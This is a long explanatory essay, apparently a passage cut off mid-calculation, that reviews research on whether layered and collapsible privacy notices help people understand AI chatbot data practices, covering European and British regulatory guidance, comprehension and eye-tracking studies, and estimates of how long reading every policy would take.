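# Do layered and collapsible notices help people understand AI terms and data use?

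## What a layered notice is and what AI companies must tell users

A person signing up for a chatbot might see three or four lines about what the company does with conversations, followed by a list of headings such as "How we use your data" and "Your choices". Each heading has an arrow that opens it, and there is an Accept button at the bottom of the screen. The person can press Accept without opening any of the headings.

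A layered notice shows a short text first and puts the detail behind headings, tabs or links. The first layer is the part visible without clicking, and folded text is whatever stays hidden until the reader clicks. The format is older than chatbots, and some versions have more than two levels. Privacy Patterns' *Layered Policy Design*, an entry in a catalogue of design solutions for privacy problems, describes one with a short summary, a longer policy divided into sections, and the full legal text underneath. The entry also warns that the levels can come to contradict each other if the company updates one and forgets the rest.

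Companies collapse text because full notices are long. *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (Méndez and Such, 2026) used two real European policies, OpenAI's from February 2024 (about 2,900 words) and TikTok's (about 6,500 words). Few people will read that much to ask a chatbot a question. The evidence on whether they understand more when most of the text sits behind headings is hard to interpret without some distinctions.

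### Selecting, shortening and folding

Layering a notice means selecting the most important points, stating them in fewer words, and collapsing the rest. Each step can be done without the others, and researchers have tested designs that come close to isolating each one.

Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, gave some parents the complete privacy policy of a children's learning app with the key statements highlighted, which selects text without cutting or hiding any. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019) reports on six online experiments for the British government. One design rewrote the terms of a room-sharing website in shorter words and sentences and left every term in view. In contrast, Xiao, Wu and Jo (2026), in *Designing for Understanding*,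 put the sections of a policy of about 2,000 words behind clickable headings without changing the text. Another version added a one-sentence preview to each heading, which also involves selecting and shortening text.

Selecting, shortening and folding text each cause different problems. Selection can leave out the one point a particular reader needed. For example, a lawyer pasting in a client's letter may care less about training than about which employees can read the conversation. Shortening can drop the "unless" or "only if" that limits a promise. Folding adds work. When the Behavioural Insights Team folded a seven-point privacy summary into a click-to-open list, people had to click seven times to see what the comparison group could see without clicking. Folding also makes the wording of headings matter a great deal. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) describes section headings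 as gatekeepers, because people skip a section if its heading suggests it doesn't concern them, however plainly the text inside is written.

The distinction also matters when a layered notice succeeds. If a company replaces a 3,000-word policy with a layered notice and its users then answer more questions correctly, the gain may come entirely from the choice of points and the plainer wording. A short notice with nothing folded beneath it would then have worked as well. This is easy to miss because "layering" has more than one meaning. In a literature review that accompanied the experiments, the Behavioural Insights Team noted that writers usually use the word for the click-to-open design but sometimes for any summary. The team found no earlier study that measured how the click-to-open design affects comprehension, so praise for layering in that older literature is weak evidence that folding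 helps.

### What the notices disclose, and whether they ask for anything

Three kinds of disclosure matter here. The first is about training data. The company that runs the chatbot decides what happens to people's conversations, so it must tell them whether it uses those conversations to train its models and whether it offers a training opt-out, a setting that stops this. The second is about the model's limits. The company that offers the chatbot to the public is responsible for warning people that its answers can be false, outdated or invented, whether or not it built the model. The third is about automated decisions, which are decisions about a person, such as refusing credit, that software makes wholly or largely by itself. The bank, employer or agency that takes the decision must give the notice, even if it bought the software from an AI company.

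Many of these notices inform people without requesting their permission. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. A company can rely instead on its "legitimate interests", a ground that requires a justification but not the person's agreement. It must still tell people what it is doing, because the duty to inform applies whatever the legal ground, according to the *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017) from the Article 29 Working Party, the EU's advisory body on data protection at the time. A company that relies on legitimate interests must also name the specific interest. A line under the chat box warning that the model makes mistakes is not a request for permission either.

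The same click on Accept may record consent to a use of data, acceptance of a contract, or only that the screen appeared. In a clickwrap, a sign-up screen where one click accepts terms that are linked but not shown, the person may never see the terms. When training on conversations is on by default, the company uses them unless the person opts out, so somebody who never reads the notice contributes data without having made a choice.

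How much people need to understand depends on the kind of notice. When a company asks for consent, the value of that consent depends partly on understanding. Ma and colleagues point out that research ethics requires information, comprehension and voluntariness for informed consent. The GDPR makes companies prove that a person consented but, by the same account, doesn't require them to verify that the person understood particular terms. For a notice that only informs, the practical test is whether people can find the objection form or the setting when they want it. For a warning, people need to remember it later, such as when an AI gives a confident answer about a drug dose.

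### How researchers measure understanding

A comprehension score is the share of questions about a notice that a person answers correctly. It depends heavily on the questions and on whether the notice is still open when the person answers them.

In a recall test, people answer questions about a policy without being able to look back at it. Ma and colleagues gave 293 parents a test of this kind with six multiple-choice questions. One question asked how a dispute over the policy would be resolved. The right answer was a binding decision by a third party outside court, and the wrong ones included a public court hearing and a vote by the app's moderators. Only 32.4% chose correctly at the first attempt, when blind guessing among the four answers would give 25%. The easiest question asked how parents can delete the information held about their child, and 78.2% were right. But two of its wrong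 answers were clearing the browser history and disabling the app on the phone, which a parent could probably rule out without reading the policy. The parents who saw the policy as plain text spent a median of ten seconds on it and still averaged 52%. Prior knowledge and luck must account for a good part of that score, so it means little without a comparison group.

In an open-book test, participants can consult the notice while they answer. Méndez and Such told participants to answer from the policy, not from memory, and gave them a link to reopen it. A typical item was a true-or-false statement on whether the platform collects location data, which one clear passage in the policy answers. This format spares participants from remembering the policy, but they still have to search it, and in a layered notice that means guessing which heading the answer is under. *Fighting the Fog* (2021), a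 study of disclosures under California privacy law, removed the need to search as well. It showed short excerpts on the same page as the questions, to measure comprehension rather than memorization. A layered notice could do well on that kind of test and badly in use, because participants don't have to find the relevant text themselves.

Inference questions can't be answered from any single sentence in the notice. For example, Méndez and Such asked whether law enforcement agencies can access all of a user's data. To answer, a reader has to combine passages from different sections and notice their conditions. In this study, participants answered inference questions about as accurately as factual ones.

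Accuracy depended far more on which company's policy people were given than on its format. The eight statements were worded identically for both companies, but the odds of a correct answer were nearly five times as high for TikTok's policy as for OpenAI's. The correct answers differed between the two policies, and the difficulty may have too, so a score of 75% on one notice can't be compared directly with 60% on another. Scores within a single study also have to be judged against guessing. Average accuracy in the five formats that Méndez and Such compared ranged from about 73% to 78%, on true-or-false items where guessing would average 50%.

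The simplest way to measure understanding is to ask people whether they understood. Ma and colleagues had parents rate the statement "I feel that I understand the privacy terms of the KidsZone app", and 85.4% agreed, though average first-attempt quiz scores across the six versions of the notice were between 52% and 63%. This gap is slightly weaker evidence of overconfidence than it appears, because parents gave the rating after the quiz, when half of the versions had already shown them the correct answers. The Behavioural Insights Team avoided this problem by asking about confidence before the questions. It included the item because it suspected that some designs give people a false sense of understanding, and its experiment on a telecoms company's terms, with 2,442 participants, roughly supported this. All three redesigns made people more confident, and none raised the overall score. This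 is a reason for caution with work such as *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025), in which participants rated the understandability of policy concepts at an average of 7.42 out of 10, since that figure measures how clear the material seemed to them.

Different measures of understanding can give different results for the same person. Suppose a chatbot's notice says that the company deletes conversations 30 days after the user removes them, and elsewhere that it trains its models on conversations unless the user opts out. An hour after reading both sentences and closing the page, a user cannot say whether the period was 30 days or 90, so she fails a recall test. With the notice open, she finds the number in seconds and passes. Asked whether deleting a conversation removes its influence from a model already trained on it, she says yes, which neither sentence supports, so she fails the inference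 question. She would also sincerely say that she had understood the notice.

The conditions before the test also matter. The Behavioural Insights Team told participants they would be asked questions and paid them about ten pence for each correct answer. Méndez and Such kept people on the policy for at least 90 seconds. People signing up for a service at home aren't paid or timed, so scores from such studies are probably closer to the best understanding a notice can produce than to what it usually produces.

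### What an eye tracker records

Some researchers observe reading directly with an eye tracker, which estimates where on the screen a person is looking many times a second (120 in the device that Xiao and colleagues used). Software then sorts these estimates into fixations, when the eye pauses briefly on one spot and takes in text, and the rapid jumps between them. What counts as a fixation depends partly on the minimum duration researchers set. That minimum was 80 milliseconds in *Desired and Undesired Effects of Energy Labels*, a study of product labels, and 100 in *Social visual attention as a treatment outcome*, a study of autistic adolescents.

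Dwell time is the total length of all fixations within a marked area, such as one paragraph. If the eye rests on a paragraph three times, for 200, 250 and 300 milliseconds, the dwell time is 750 milliseconds and the fixation count is three. These measures show differences in reading that people do not report. Participants in the study by Xiao and colleagues rated their own carefulness at about 5 out of 10 whichever layout they saw, although the eye tracker recorded clear differences in how long they looked at the text.

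Inferring understanding from where people look relies on the eye-mind hypothesis, the assumption that people mostly attend to what they look at. This assumption often fails in reading. Mézière, Hautala and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading*, cite research that puts mind wandering at around 20 to 40% of reading time. Several studies they reviewed found longer average fixations and reading times during mind wandering, though others found no such link. A long dwell time may therefore mean that someone is reading carefully, struggling with the text, or not paying attention to it. Xiao and colleagues call their measures indirect indicators of mental processing.

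Dwell time is harder to interpret when a notice has collapsed sections. Readers who leave sections closed have less text in front of them, so a shorter dwell time on a layered notice may mean that they paid less attention or only that they had less to read. Researchers can rule out reading where an eye tracker records no fixations, but even where it records many, they still need comprehension questions to find out whether people understood the text.

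### Three positions

Supporters of layering, including the Article 29 Working Party and the think tank Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2018), argue that a company can give full information and still be understood if it provides a short first layer and makes the details easy to reach. Xiao and colleagues argue that understanding depends on sustained attention, and that layout can guide this attention but not create it. Others would protect people who will never read a notice in any format through measures such as limits on what companies may do with data or defaults that keep conversations out of training.

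## The case for layered notices

Supporters of layering argue that a privacy notice must meet two conflicting demands. The law requires it to be complete, which makes it long, but people understand short notices better. The Center for Information Policy Leadership, based at the law firm Hunton & Williams, concludes in its guide for companies, *Ten steps to develop a multilayered privacy notice*, that "it is impossible to have both sets of requirements in one document". It therefore advises companies to write a condensed notice for people to read and a complete one for the law, and to link the two.

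### How the idea reached the regulators

Many companies began publishing privacy notices in the 1990s, and the notices grew more complicated as the companies' uses of data did. In 2003 an international conference of data protection commissioners in Sydney endorsed a very simple first notice on six topics, with a link to a detailed legal one, according to Hunton & Williams' *Familiar Concept of Multilayered Notices May Prove Helpful in NTIA's Multistakeholder Process* (2012). In March 2004 regulators, consumer leaders and businesses met in Berlin and proposed an even shorter third layer for small screens and paper coupons. The Article 29 Working Party endorsed multilayered notices in December 2004.

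The Center's condensed notice is less than a page long. Its six headings are scope, personal information collected, uses and sharing, choices, important information, and how to contact the company. The Center advised companies to describe routine sharing with contractors only in the full notice, but to include in the condensed one any use of data that people wouldn't reasonably expect.

Companies had their own reasons to like layered notices. In a letter to the US Federal Trade Commission, the Center for Information Policy Leadership (2007) said that forty organisations, including financial companies, supported it. One condensed notice could serve many countries, and Procter & Gamble, MSN and IBM each published theirs in more than 40 languages. The Center also argued that layered notices would improve public understanding, but the research it cited measured whether people liked or trusted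 notices, not whether they understood them. Surveys in four places found that people preferred condensed notices to longer ones, and the US Postal Service chose its notice because it scored highest in a survey of public trust.

### What belongs in the first layer

The current European advice is in transparency guidelines that the Article 29 Working Party revised in April 2018 and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, later endorsed. The guidelines recommend that the first layer state who the company is, why it uses the data and what rights people have. It should also cover the processing that affects people most and any that could surprise them. Someone who reads only this layer should be able to tell what the processing will mean for them.

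The Working Party acknowledged an "inherent tension" in the GDPR between giving comprehensive information and being concise. In its view, layering can ease it by changing the order of the information without removing any. The company must still give people every item the GDPR requires, all of which have equal status, and should also offer the entire text in one place. The first layer should give an overview of the information in the other layers and where to find it. The Working Party warned against "nested pages that require several clicks" and suggested that privacy information in an app should never be more than two taps away.

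Under these guidelines, a chatbot company might write: "We use your conversations to answer you and to train our models. Our staff read some of them. You can turn training off, see your data or ask us to delete it." With the company's name added, this first layer is about 35 words long. The legal basis, storage periods and list of contractors would go under headings.

The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives similar advice. Its *What methods can we use to provide privacy information?*, which notes that the data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 are now in force, still recommends layering. The top layer usually needs to cover who the company is, what information it collects and why. Companies have some discretion over the rest, but the top layer should always give "prominent, early warning" of any use that people would probably find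 unexpected or objectionable, or that would significantly affect them. The European guidelines no longer bind companies under British law, though the ICO says they may still be helpful.

The rule about surprises makes the case for layering much stronger, because layering then helps even people who never open a heading. They still learn the facts most likely to change their minds, and the folded text mostly confirms what they would have assumed anyway. However, the company decides what counts as surprising, and it has an incentive to regard its own practices as ordinary. The ICO suggests that companies that are unsure consult their customers or run focus groups. The Working Party also mentioned user testing, but said only that companies "may wish" to do it.

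### Why a short first layer might help

The first argument for layered notices is that people spend far less time on policies than it would take to read them. Cranor (2012), in *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, cites an estimate that reading the policy of every website a person visits once a year would take 244 hours. Ebert, Ackermann and Scheppler (2021), in *Bolder is Better*, describe an earlier experiment in which people spent an average of 74 seconds on a policy of 7,977 words, and another in which they spent about a minute on one of 451 words. At 280 words a minute, that is enough time to read about 4% of the long policy and about 60% of the short one. The comparison is rough because the experiments involved different people. But if people give a notice about a minute whatever its length, a company can at least choose what they see in that time.

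People may also be more willing to start reading a notice if they see three lines rather than 20 screens, because they can tell they will finish soon. The Working Party described the problem with long notices as "information fatigue".

Headings are supposed to help people find what they need in the folded text, so that someone who wants to know how long a company keeps voice recordings can go straight to that section. The detail also stays available to people who need it, including some who aren't customers. Cranor quotes Federal Trade Commission staff, who considered public privacy notices especially valuable to advocacy groups and regulators. A company that published only the short text would leave these readers with little to check.

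### Do people notice short notices?

Ebert and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for a short first layer because they didn't tell participants to read the notice. They asked members of a German online panel for feedback on a fictitious fitness-tracking app, presented as new, and analysed the responses of 2,274 people. Most versions of the app included a notice of 54 or 55 words about four data practices. One group saw the notice on its own screen, another saw it in four pieces, each at the bottom of the relevant feature's screen, and a third saw only a link to it.

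The researchers also varied what the notice disclosed. In the mild version, the app encrypted location data, kept it on the phone and shared it with nobody. In the intrusive version, it stored the data unencrypted in the cloud and shared it with advertising partners. After some unrelated questions, participants answered eight recall questions, each with five possible answers.

A control group saw no notice and had to guess. Random guessing would produce 1.6 correct answers, but this group's guesses matched 2.80 of the mild answers and only 1.35 of the intrusive ones. People assumed the app would treat their data fairly well, so they did not expect intrusive practices.

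After adjusting for these guesses, the researchers found that a separate screen added 2.24 correct answers on average. Splitting the notice across the feature screens added 1.10, and the link added 0.09. Only 16 of the 652 people who saw the link clicked it.

When the notice appeared on a separate screen, people gave 2.64 more correct answers about intrusive practices and 1.84 more about mild ones. The notice about intrusive practices also lowered their intention to use the app by about one point on a six-point scale. When the same facts were behind a link, the researchers found no effect on people's trust in the app or their intention to use it. These results support the rule about surprises and the idea that people take in a short text if it is put directly in front of them.

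The poor result for the split notice casts some doubt on advice from the ICO and the Working Party. Both recommend "just-in-time" notices, which give a brief explanation when a person provides a particular piece of data. Ebert and colleagues had expected placement next to the relevant feature to help, but people spent only about two or three seconds on the split notice, compared with 8 to 11 seconds on the separate screen. Reading the full notice would take about 12 seconds. The researchers suggest that some disruption may be necessary for people to notice privacy information at all. Their split notices were placed unobtrusively at the bottom of a screen, though, and a pop-up might do better.

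The gains were also limited. People who saw the separate screen answered about four to four and a half of the eight questions correctly, including lucky guesses, even though they had just seen a notice short enough to fit in one or two text messages. A first layer that follows the European guidelines would often have to cover more than four practices. Participants used the app in a computer browser and gave it no real personal data, so they may have behaved differently from people installing an app on their phones.

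More importantly, this wasn't a test of a layered notice, because the separate screen had nothing folded beneath it. The version with the link shows what can happen to folded text, even when it is only 55 words of plain language.

### Can people find the details?

The evidence that people can use a layered notice to look things up is weaker. Patrick Gage Kelley, Lorrie Cranor and two colleagues tested this with 764 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Their summary appears in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Papers for Policy Makers* (2010). Each person saw one of five formats: two standardised tables modelled on nutrition labels, a short text version of standardised information, a conventional full policy, or a layered policy. Companies were already using the last two kinds.

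Participants answered 15 questions with the policies available. Some questions required them to find a single fact, and others to combine two passages or compare two companies' policies. All three standardised formats produced significantly more correct answers than the full text. The researchers report no such gain for the layered policy and describe a large divide between the standardised formats and both the layered and full-text policies.

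People using the layered policy were significantly faster than people using the full text. Those using the standardised formats were 26 to 32% faster than those using the full text and 22% faster than those using the layered policy, which implies that layering saved very roughly a tenth of the time. Only 78 people saw the layered version, according to Privacy Patterns, so the study could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. But McDonald, Reeder and colleagues had already found, in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, that people answered faster but less accurately with layered policies.

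Kelley's team attributed the weak result partly to the extra work of going from the short layer to the full policy to understand a specific practice. Cranor later gave a more specific explanation. When her group tested the kind of notice the Center had promoted, people didn't know where in the top layer to look for particular facts, or when they needed to click through for something it had left out. The Center had standardised the headings but let companies decide what to put under each one.

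This makes omissions hard to interpret. If a chatbot's first layer doesn't mention advertisers, the company might not share conversations with them, or it might disclose the sharing in the folded text. A reader can't tell which without clicking, and may not think to click. Two of the standardised formats avoided this problem by stating when a company did not do something.

Supporters of layering can fairly reply that these results are evidence against a badly designed first layer, not against layering itself. Cranor herself suggested that people might one day click on a cell of her table to see more detail, which would make it a layered notice with a standardised first layer. Malcolm Crompton, a former Australian privacy commissioner who had worked on layered notices, called the research interesting in *Better Formats for Privacy Notices* (2010) and reported its conclusion that the standardised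 table worked best.

I think this reply is right as far as it goes, but it gives most of the credit to standardisation.

 

Shortening a notice may not help either. The Behavioural Insights Team's guide for businesses (2019) lists summary tables and shortened terms among the techniques with mixed evidence.

### What would count against layering

If supporters are right, people who see a layered notice should answer more questions correctly about the points in its first layer than people who see the full text, and do no worse on the rest. People looking for a particular detail should find it faster without making more mistakes. So far, the study by Kelley and colleagues supports only the claim about speed.

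A harder test would compare a layered notice with its first layer alone. People whose questions the first layer doesn't answer should do better with the layered version. If they don't, the collapsed text may still satisfy the law and help regulators, but it doesn't help users understand more.

It would also count against layering if people mistook the first layer for the whole notice and became more confident about things it doesn't mention. They would then be worse off than people who knew they hadn't read the policy.

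A low opening rate is less harmful than it looks if the folded text contains nothing people would have wanted to know before agreeing, but it is a serious problem if the text would have changed their decision. For example, a chatbot company might write in the first layer that it "improves its services" and put the fact that it trains models on private conversations under a heading that almost nobody opens.

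## The case that understanding depends on attention

A chatbot company can state in the first layer of its notice that it trains models on conversations, and a user can still look at the sentence without taking it in. Xiao and colleagues argue that understanding depends on sustained attention, which a layout can direct but not create. They say this also explains why earlier redesigns, including comics and tables modelled on nutrition labels, made policies more pleasant to use without consistently improving comprehension.

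Those redesigns have had mixed results. Kelley's standardised tables improved accuracy, but participants were reading to answer questions, and people signing up for an app usually have no such reason to read.

### How readers put a text together

*The effects of the number of links and navigation support* (Madrid, Van Oostendorp and Puerta Melguizo, 2009) summarises the psychologist Walter Kintsch's description of comprehension as a cycle. The reader takes in a few ideas and combines them with whatever is still active in working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. The most active ideas stay available for the next few sentences and the rest fade.

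Reading in this way produces a "textbase", a mental record of what the sentences state. If the reader also connects those statements to what they already know, they form a "situation model", an understanding of what the text describes. People with only a textbase can repeat what a policy states but struggle to work out what follows from it.

Suppose one section of a chatbot's policy defines "content" as everything a user types or uploads. Another section states that the company trains its models on content, and a third states that turning training off affects only new conversations. A user who uploaded a medical letter last week wants to know whether the company can train on it. She has to combine all three statements to learn that it can. If the sections are collapsed and she opens only "Your choices", she may turn training off and assume the letter is safe.

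Experts can often fill such gaps from memory. According to research cited in *Reading Strategies and Hypertext Comprehension*, newcomers to a subject can't do so without explicit guidance on how the pieces relate. Most people are newcomers to a chatbot's data policy.

Connecting sentences also takes continuous attention. In the "cascade model" described by Mézière and colleagues, a reader whose mind drifts responds less to individual words, so they process sentences less well and understand less of the whole text. Bonifacci, Viroli and colleagues (2022), in *The relationship between mind wandering and reading comprehension*, combined 73 correlations from 25 papers and found a modest average of −.21, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The relationship appeared when researchers interrupted people during reading to ask what they were thinking about, but not when they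 used questionnaires about people's general tendency to daydream.

Attention is only part of the explanation, though. In *Mind wandering increases linearly with text difficulty*, people whose minds wandered during a text answered fewer questions about it correctly, even after the researchers controlled for general comprehension ability. Harder texts also lowered comprehension, but about 88% of that effect did not come through mind wandering. A company that held its users' attention on a badly written policy would still leave many of them confused.

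### The cost of deciding what to open

Readers of a collapsible notice have to decide whether to open each section. In 2007 Diana DeStefano and Jo-Anne LeFevre reviewed research on hypertext, which is text that people move through by clicking links. According to Madrid and colleagues, they proposed that links can impair understanding because deciding whether to follow one uses working memory that the reader needs for the text, and because the link may lead to an unrelated passage that interrupts the reader's train of thought. DeStefano and LeFevre therefore predicted that people would learn less from pages with more links.

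Madrid and colleagues tested this with 42 students who had not studied the brain. The students read a 4,440-word text about it, split into 21 pages, and after each page they chose the next from either three or eight links. Some students saw arrows marking the two links most closely related to the page they had just read. While the students worked, the researchers played occasional beeps and timed how quickly they pressed a key in response, because people respond more slowly during more demanding tasks.

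Choosing a link was more demanding than reading. Students' responses were 241 milliseconds slower than normal while they were choosing and 174 milliseconds slower while they were reading. But students with eight links showed no more mental load than those with three and learned no less. They took longer to choose, about 13 seconds instead of 9, and seemed to read the pages in a slightly less coherent order.

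The order in which students read the pages seemed to matter more. Those who saw the arrows followed a more coherent path through the text. They answered 4.5 of the 10 inference questions correctly, compared with 3.3 for students without arrows, but did no better on questions they could answer from a single page. This fits Kintsch's account, in which people can remember individual statements without understanding how they relate.

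A collapsible notice may avoid some of this problem because its sections usually stay in their original order, so a reader can open them from top to bottom. However, the students had to read every page, so the experiment couldn't measure the harm from skipping, which is the bigger risk when people can press Accept at any time.

Skimming doesn't always reduce understanding much. Fitzsimmons, Jayes and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of skim reading and navigation when reading hyperlinks*, asked 32 people to read short, edited Wikipedia articles carefully and then to skim others. Skimming halved the average time per article, from 31 seconds to 16, but only reduced the share of correct answers from 91% to 86%. The test used simple yes-or-no questions, so it probably didn't detect all of the lost understanding.

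In a second experiment, a different group could click from article to article. These people scored 66% when reading carefully and 60% when skimming, even though they spent longer on each page than the first group. The researchers warn against attributing the whole drop to clicking, because they asked far fewer questions this time and people may have treated the questions as a distraction. Eye tracking showed that people spent some of the extra time looking back at the linked words while deciding where to go next.

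Fitzsimmons and colleagues also compared how long people looked at rare and common words. Readers normally look longer at rare words. When people skimmed, they did this only for linked words, which suggests that they processed the other words less deeply. In a privacy policy, rare words such as "arbitration" or "pseudonymised" often determine what a sentence means.

The researchers compare a person skimming to a bird picking berries, which leaves a bush once another looks more rewarding. A person who opens the first of nine headings in a notice and finds two paragraphs of legal boilerplate has good reason to expect the same under the other eight.

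People also use the appearance of a page to judge what matters. In *The impact of hyperlinks, skim reading and perceived importance* (Jayes, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2022), people rated the importance of sentences in Wikipedia articles, generally giving higher ratings to sentences with links and those near the top of the page. When another group skimmed the articles, the time they spent looking at each sentence depended less on these ratings, which suggests that skimmers are worse at picking out the important parts. A company can help readers by putting important facts at the top, but it can also make a troubling fact look minor by putting it under the last heading.

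This research also offers some support for good headings. Naumann, Richter and colleagues (2007) found that signals that help people navigate a hypertext may compensate for weaker reading skills. The one-sentence previews that Xiao and colleagues tested are such signals.

### An eye-tracking study of three layouts

In a study presented in 2026, Xiao and colleagues combined material from the policies of TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and Snapchat into one policy of about 2,000 words. They recruited 52people through a university research pool for course credit and obtained usable eye-tracking data from 48. Their average age was about 21, and 41 of the 48 were women.

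The researchers told participants they were testing a new social media interface. After a mock sign-up, each person saw the policy in one of three randomly assigned layouts: continuous scrolling text with bold section headings, collapsed sections with only the headings visible, or collapsed sections with headings and a one-sentence preview of each. Participants then did a short unrelated task before answering questions about the policy and rating the interface. Because nobody had told them to read the policy carefully, the conditions were closer to a real sign-up than in many comprehension studies.

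| Layout | People | Average dwell time | Satisfaction | Stimulation | Sense of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolling text | 17 | 8.0 seconds | 5.12 | 4.12 | 6.11 |
| Collapsible sections | 15 | 5.9 seconds | 7.25 | 6.31 | 6.82 |
| Collapsible sections with previews | 16 | 6.2 seconds | 5.35 | 3.88 | 5.07 |

People given scrolling text mostly read from top to bottom, although their attention often declined later in the policy. Those given collapsible sections often skipped sections and jumped between them. With previews added, people skipped fewer sections and read in a more coherent order.

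On average, participants answered 63% of the questions correctly, and the researchers found no significant effect of layout. Scores did vary with attention. Longer dwell time went with more correct answers (a correlation of .33), while longer individual fixations went with slightly fewer (−.10). The researchers took this second result as a sign that people were struggling with the text.

People were most satisfied with the collapsible sections without previews, even though this layout produced the most fragmented reading. Xiao and colleagues suggest that clicking made people feel in control. They also write that people rated the scrolling text lowest throughout, but their own figures show the version with previews lowest on stimulation and control. They warn that an engaging interface could give people a false sense of understanding. These ratings don't show that this happened, because they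 measure how people felt about the interface, not how much they thought they understood.

### How little people read

Reading the full policy would have taken much longer than participants spent on it. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2024) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, 2,000 words take about 8.4 minutes. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so even someone reading at 300 would need nearly seven minutes.

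The dwell times of six to eight seconds appear to be averages per section. Xiao and colleagues don't say so, but they divided the policy into nine sections for analysis. Multiplying by nine gives about 72 seconds for the scrolling text, 53 for the collapsible sections and 56 for the version with previews. By this estimate, people spent between a tenth and a seventh of the time needed to read the whole policy. If the figures covered the whole policy, even people with the scrolling text had time to read only about 30 words.

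Reading therefore probably doesn't explain all of the 63%. While 87.5% of participants correctly answered the question about personalised advertising, only 27.1% correctly answered the one about two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. Many students probably knew before the experiment that social media companies personalise adverts. *The Challenges and Impact of Privacy Policy Comprehension* (2020) cites research suggesting that people project their expectations onto privacy notices. Xiao and colleagues had no control group like the one Ebert and colleagues used, so they couldn't tell how many questions people would have answered correctly without seeing the policy.

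### How much weight the results can bear

The calculations below are inferences from the published figures. Xiao and colleagues don't make them, though they do call their study exploratory.

With about 16 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two layouts only if that difference was very large, roughly one standard deviation. On a nine-question quiz, this might be 15 to 20 percentage points, enough to raise the average from 63% to about 80%. The five formats that Méndez and Such compared differed by only about five points, which a study of this size would usually miss.

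The lack of a significant layout effect is therefore weak evidence that layout makes no difference. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) point out in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* that such a result can mean either that there is no effect or the study wasn't sensitive enough to find it.

The correlations have a different problem, because Xiao and colleagues seem to have counted each section as a separate observation. They report a p-value of .043 for the correlation of −.10. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship. With 48 people, a correlation that weak would have a p-value of about .5. It falls to .043 only with around 400 observations, and 48 people multiplied by nine sections gives 432.

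The spread of the scores supports this. The researchers report a standard deviation of 0.48 for accuracy, which is what single right-or-wrong answers produce when 63% are right. Each person's average over several questions would normally have a much smaller standard deviation.

Counting this way makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because a careful reader is likely to be careful in several sections. *Data analysis in medical education research* describes a similar case in which researchers had six doctors each interpret eight heart traces and treated the results as a sample of 48. The number of independent observations in such a study is between the number of people and the number of data points.

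If each participant counts only once and the correlation stays at .33, its 95% confidence interval runs from about .05 to .56, so the true relationship could be anything from almost nothing to fairly strong. The correlation of −.10 could easily be due to chance, which leaves little support for the idea that long fixations indicated difficulty.

But the correlation might not stay at .33. Suppose the section on advertising came early, when people were still reading, and the one on two-factor authentication came near the end. Dwell time and accuracy would both be high for the first section and low for the second, even if reading had no effect on anyone's answers. Pooling the sections would turn this difference into a correlation.

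The results on which layout held attention longest are also odd. Xiao and colleagues report that people looked at the version with previews for significantly less time than at either of the others, although its average was higher than that of the plain collapsible version. Their test compares ranks, not averages, and it placed the two collapsible versions at opposite ends, with the scrolling text between them. If people spent the least time on the version with previews, they spent the most on the plain collapsible sections, which fits badly with how often they skipped them. The researchers may have reported the direction backwards. In that case, the previews held attention longest on a typical section, but without a detectable gain in comprehension.

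### Does attention cause understanding?

Even a precise correlation wouldn't show that looking longer made people understand more. Makin and Orban de Xivry advise researchers to use causal language only when they have deliberately changed the supposed cause. Xiao and colleagues randomly assigned the layout, but participants chose how long to look.

Interest could explain both the longer looking and the better scores. Research cited in *Demotivated, but still attentive* links greater motivation and interest in a topic to less mind wandering. A student who worries about online tracking might read the policy for longer but might also already know the answers from the news. Skilled readers may read for longer because they find legal text less tiring, but they would remember more of it anyway. Prior knowledge can have the same effect, since people who know the subject find the text easier to understand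 and can answer some questions without reading it.

Understanding could also affect attention. People who understand the opening section have more reason to keep reading than people who find it baffling. Some of these factors could also hide a real effect of attention. For example, skilled readers need less time for the same text, which would weaken the correlation.

The absence of a layout effect is no evidence against the attention theory either. People randomly assigned the scrolling text spent more time on it than others spent on the collapsible sections, so if attention causes understanding, they should have scored higher. But the gap in average dwell time was small compared with the variation within each group. Even if the whole correlation of .33 were causal, the gap would raise scores by only about two percentage points, far too little for this study to detect.

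A proper test of whether attention improves understanding would randomly assign some people to spend longer on the same text. What Ma and colleagues did with parents is closer to this. Nili Steinfeld's earlier eye-tracking experiment, from 2016, doesn't settle the question because it looked at how presenting a policy by default affects whether people read it.

How much attention people need also depends on the length of the text. Ten seconds was nearly enough to read the short notice that Ebert and colleagues put on its own screen. The same ten seconds would cover about 2% of the policy in the study by Xiao and colleagues, who collapsed the policy's sections without shortening their text.

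## The case for rules that protect people who do not read

People might find time to read one short notice, but they receive many. Some legal scholars argue that neither better layouts nor more effort can solve this problem, and that the law should assume people have read nothing and protect them accordingly.

### How long it would take to read everything

The best-known number supporting this view is McDonald and Cranor's estimate that an American would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy policies of the websites they visit. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) calculated this by multiplying the time needed to read one policy by the number of websites an American visits in a year.

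The policies of 75 popular websites had a typical length of 2,514 words. At 250 words a minute, that takes ten minutes. The number of websites was harder to estimate because the market research company Nielsen had only weekly and monthly figures. People visited 40 websites a week at home, which would make 160 in four weeks if they never returned to one, but the monthly figure was 119, or 74% of that. McDonald and Cranor assumed that repeat visits would reduce the yearly total by the same proportion. For websites visited at work, the figure was 66%. They then split the sites that people visited in both places:

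- Work: 59 sites a month × 12 × 0.66 = 467 a year
- Home: 112 sites a month × 12 × 0.74 = 995 a year
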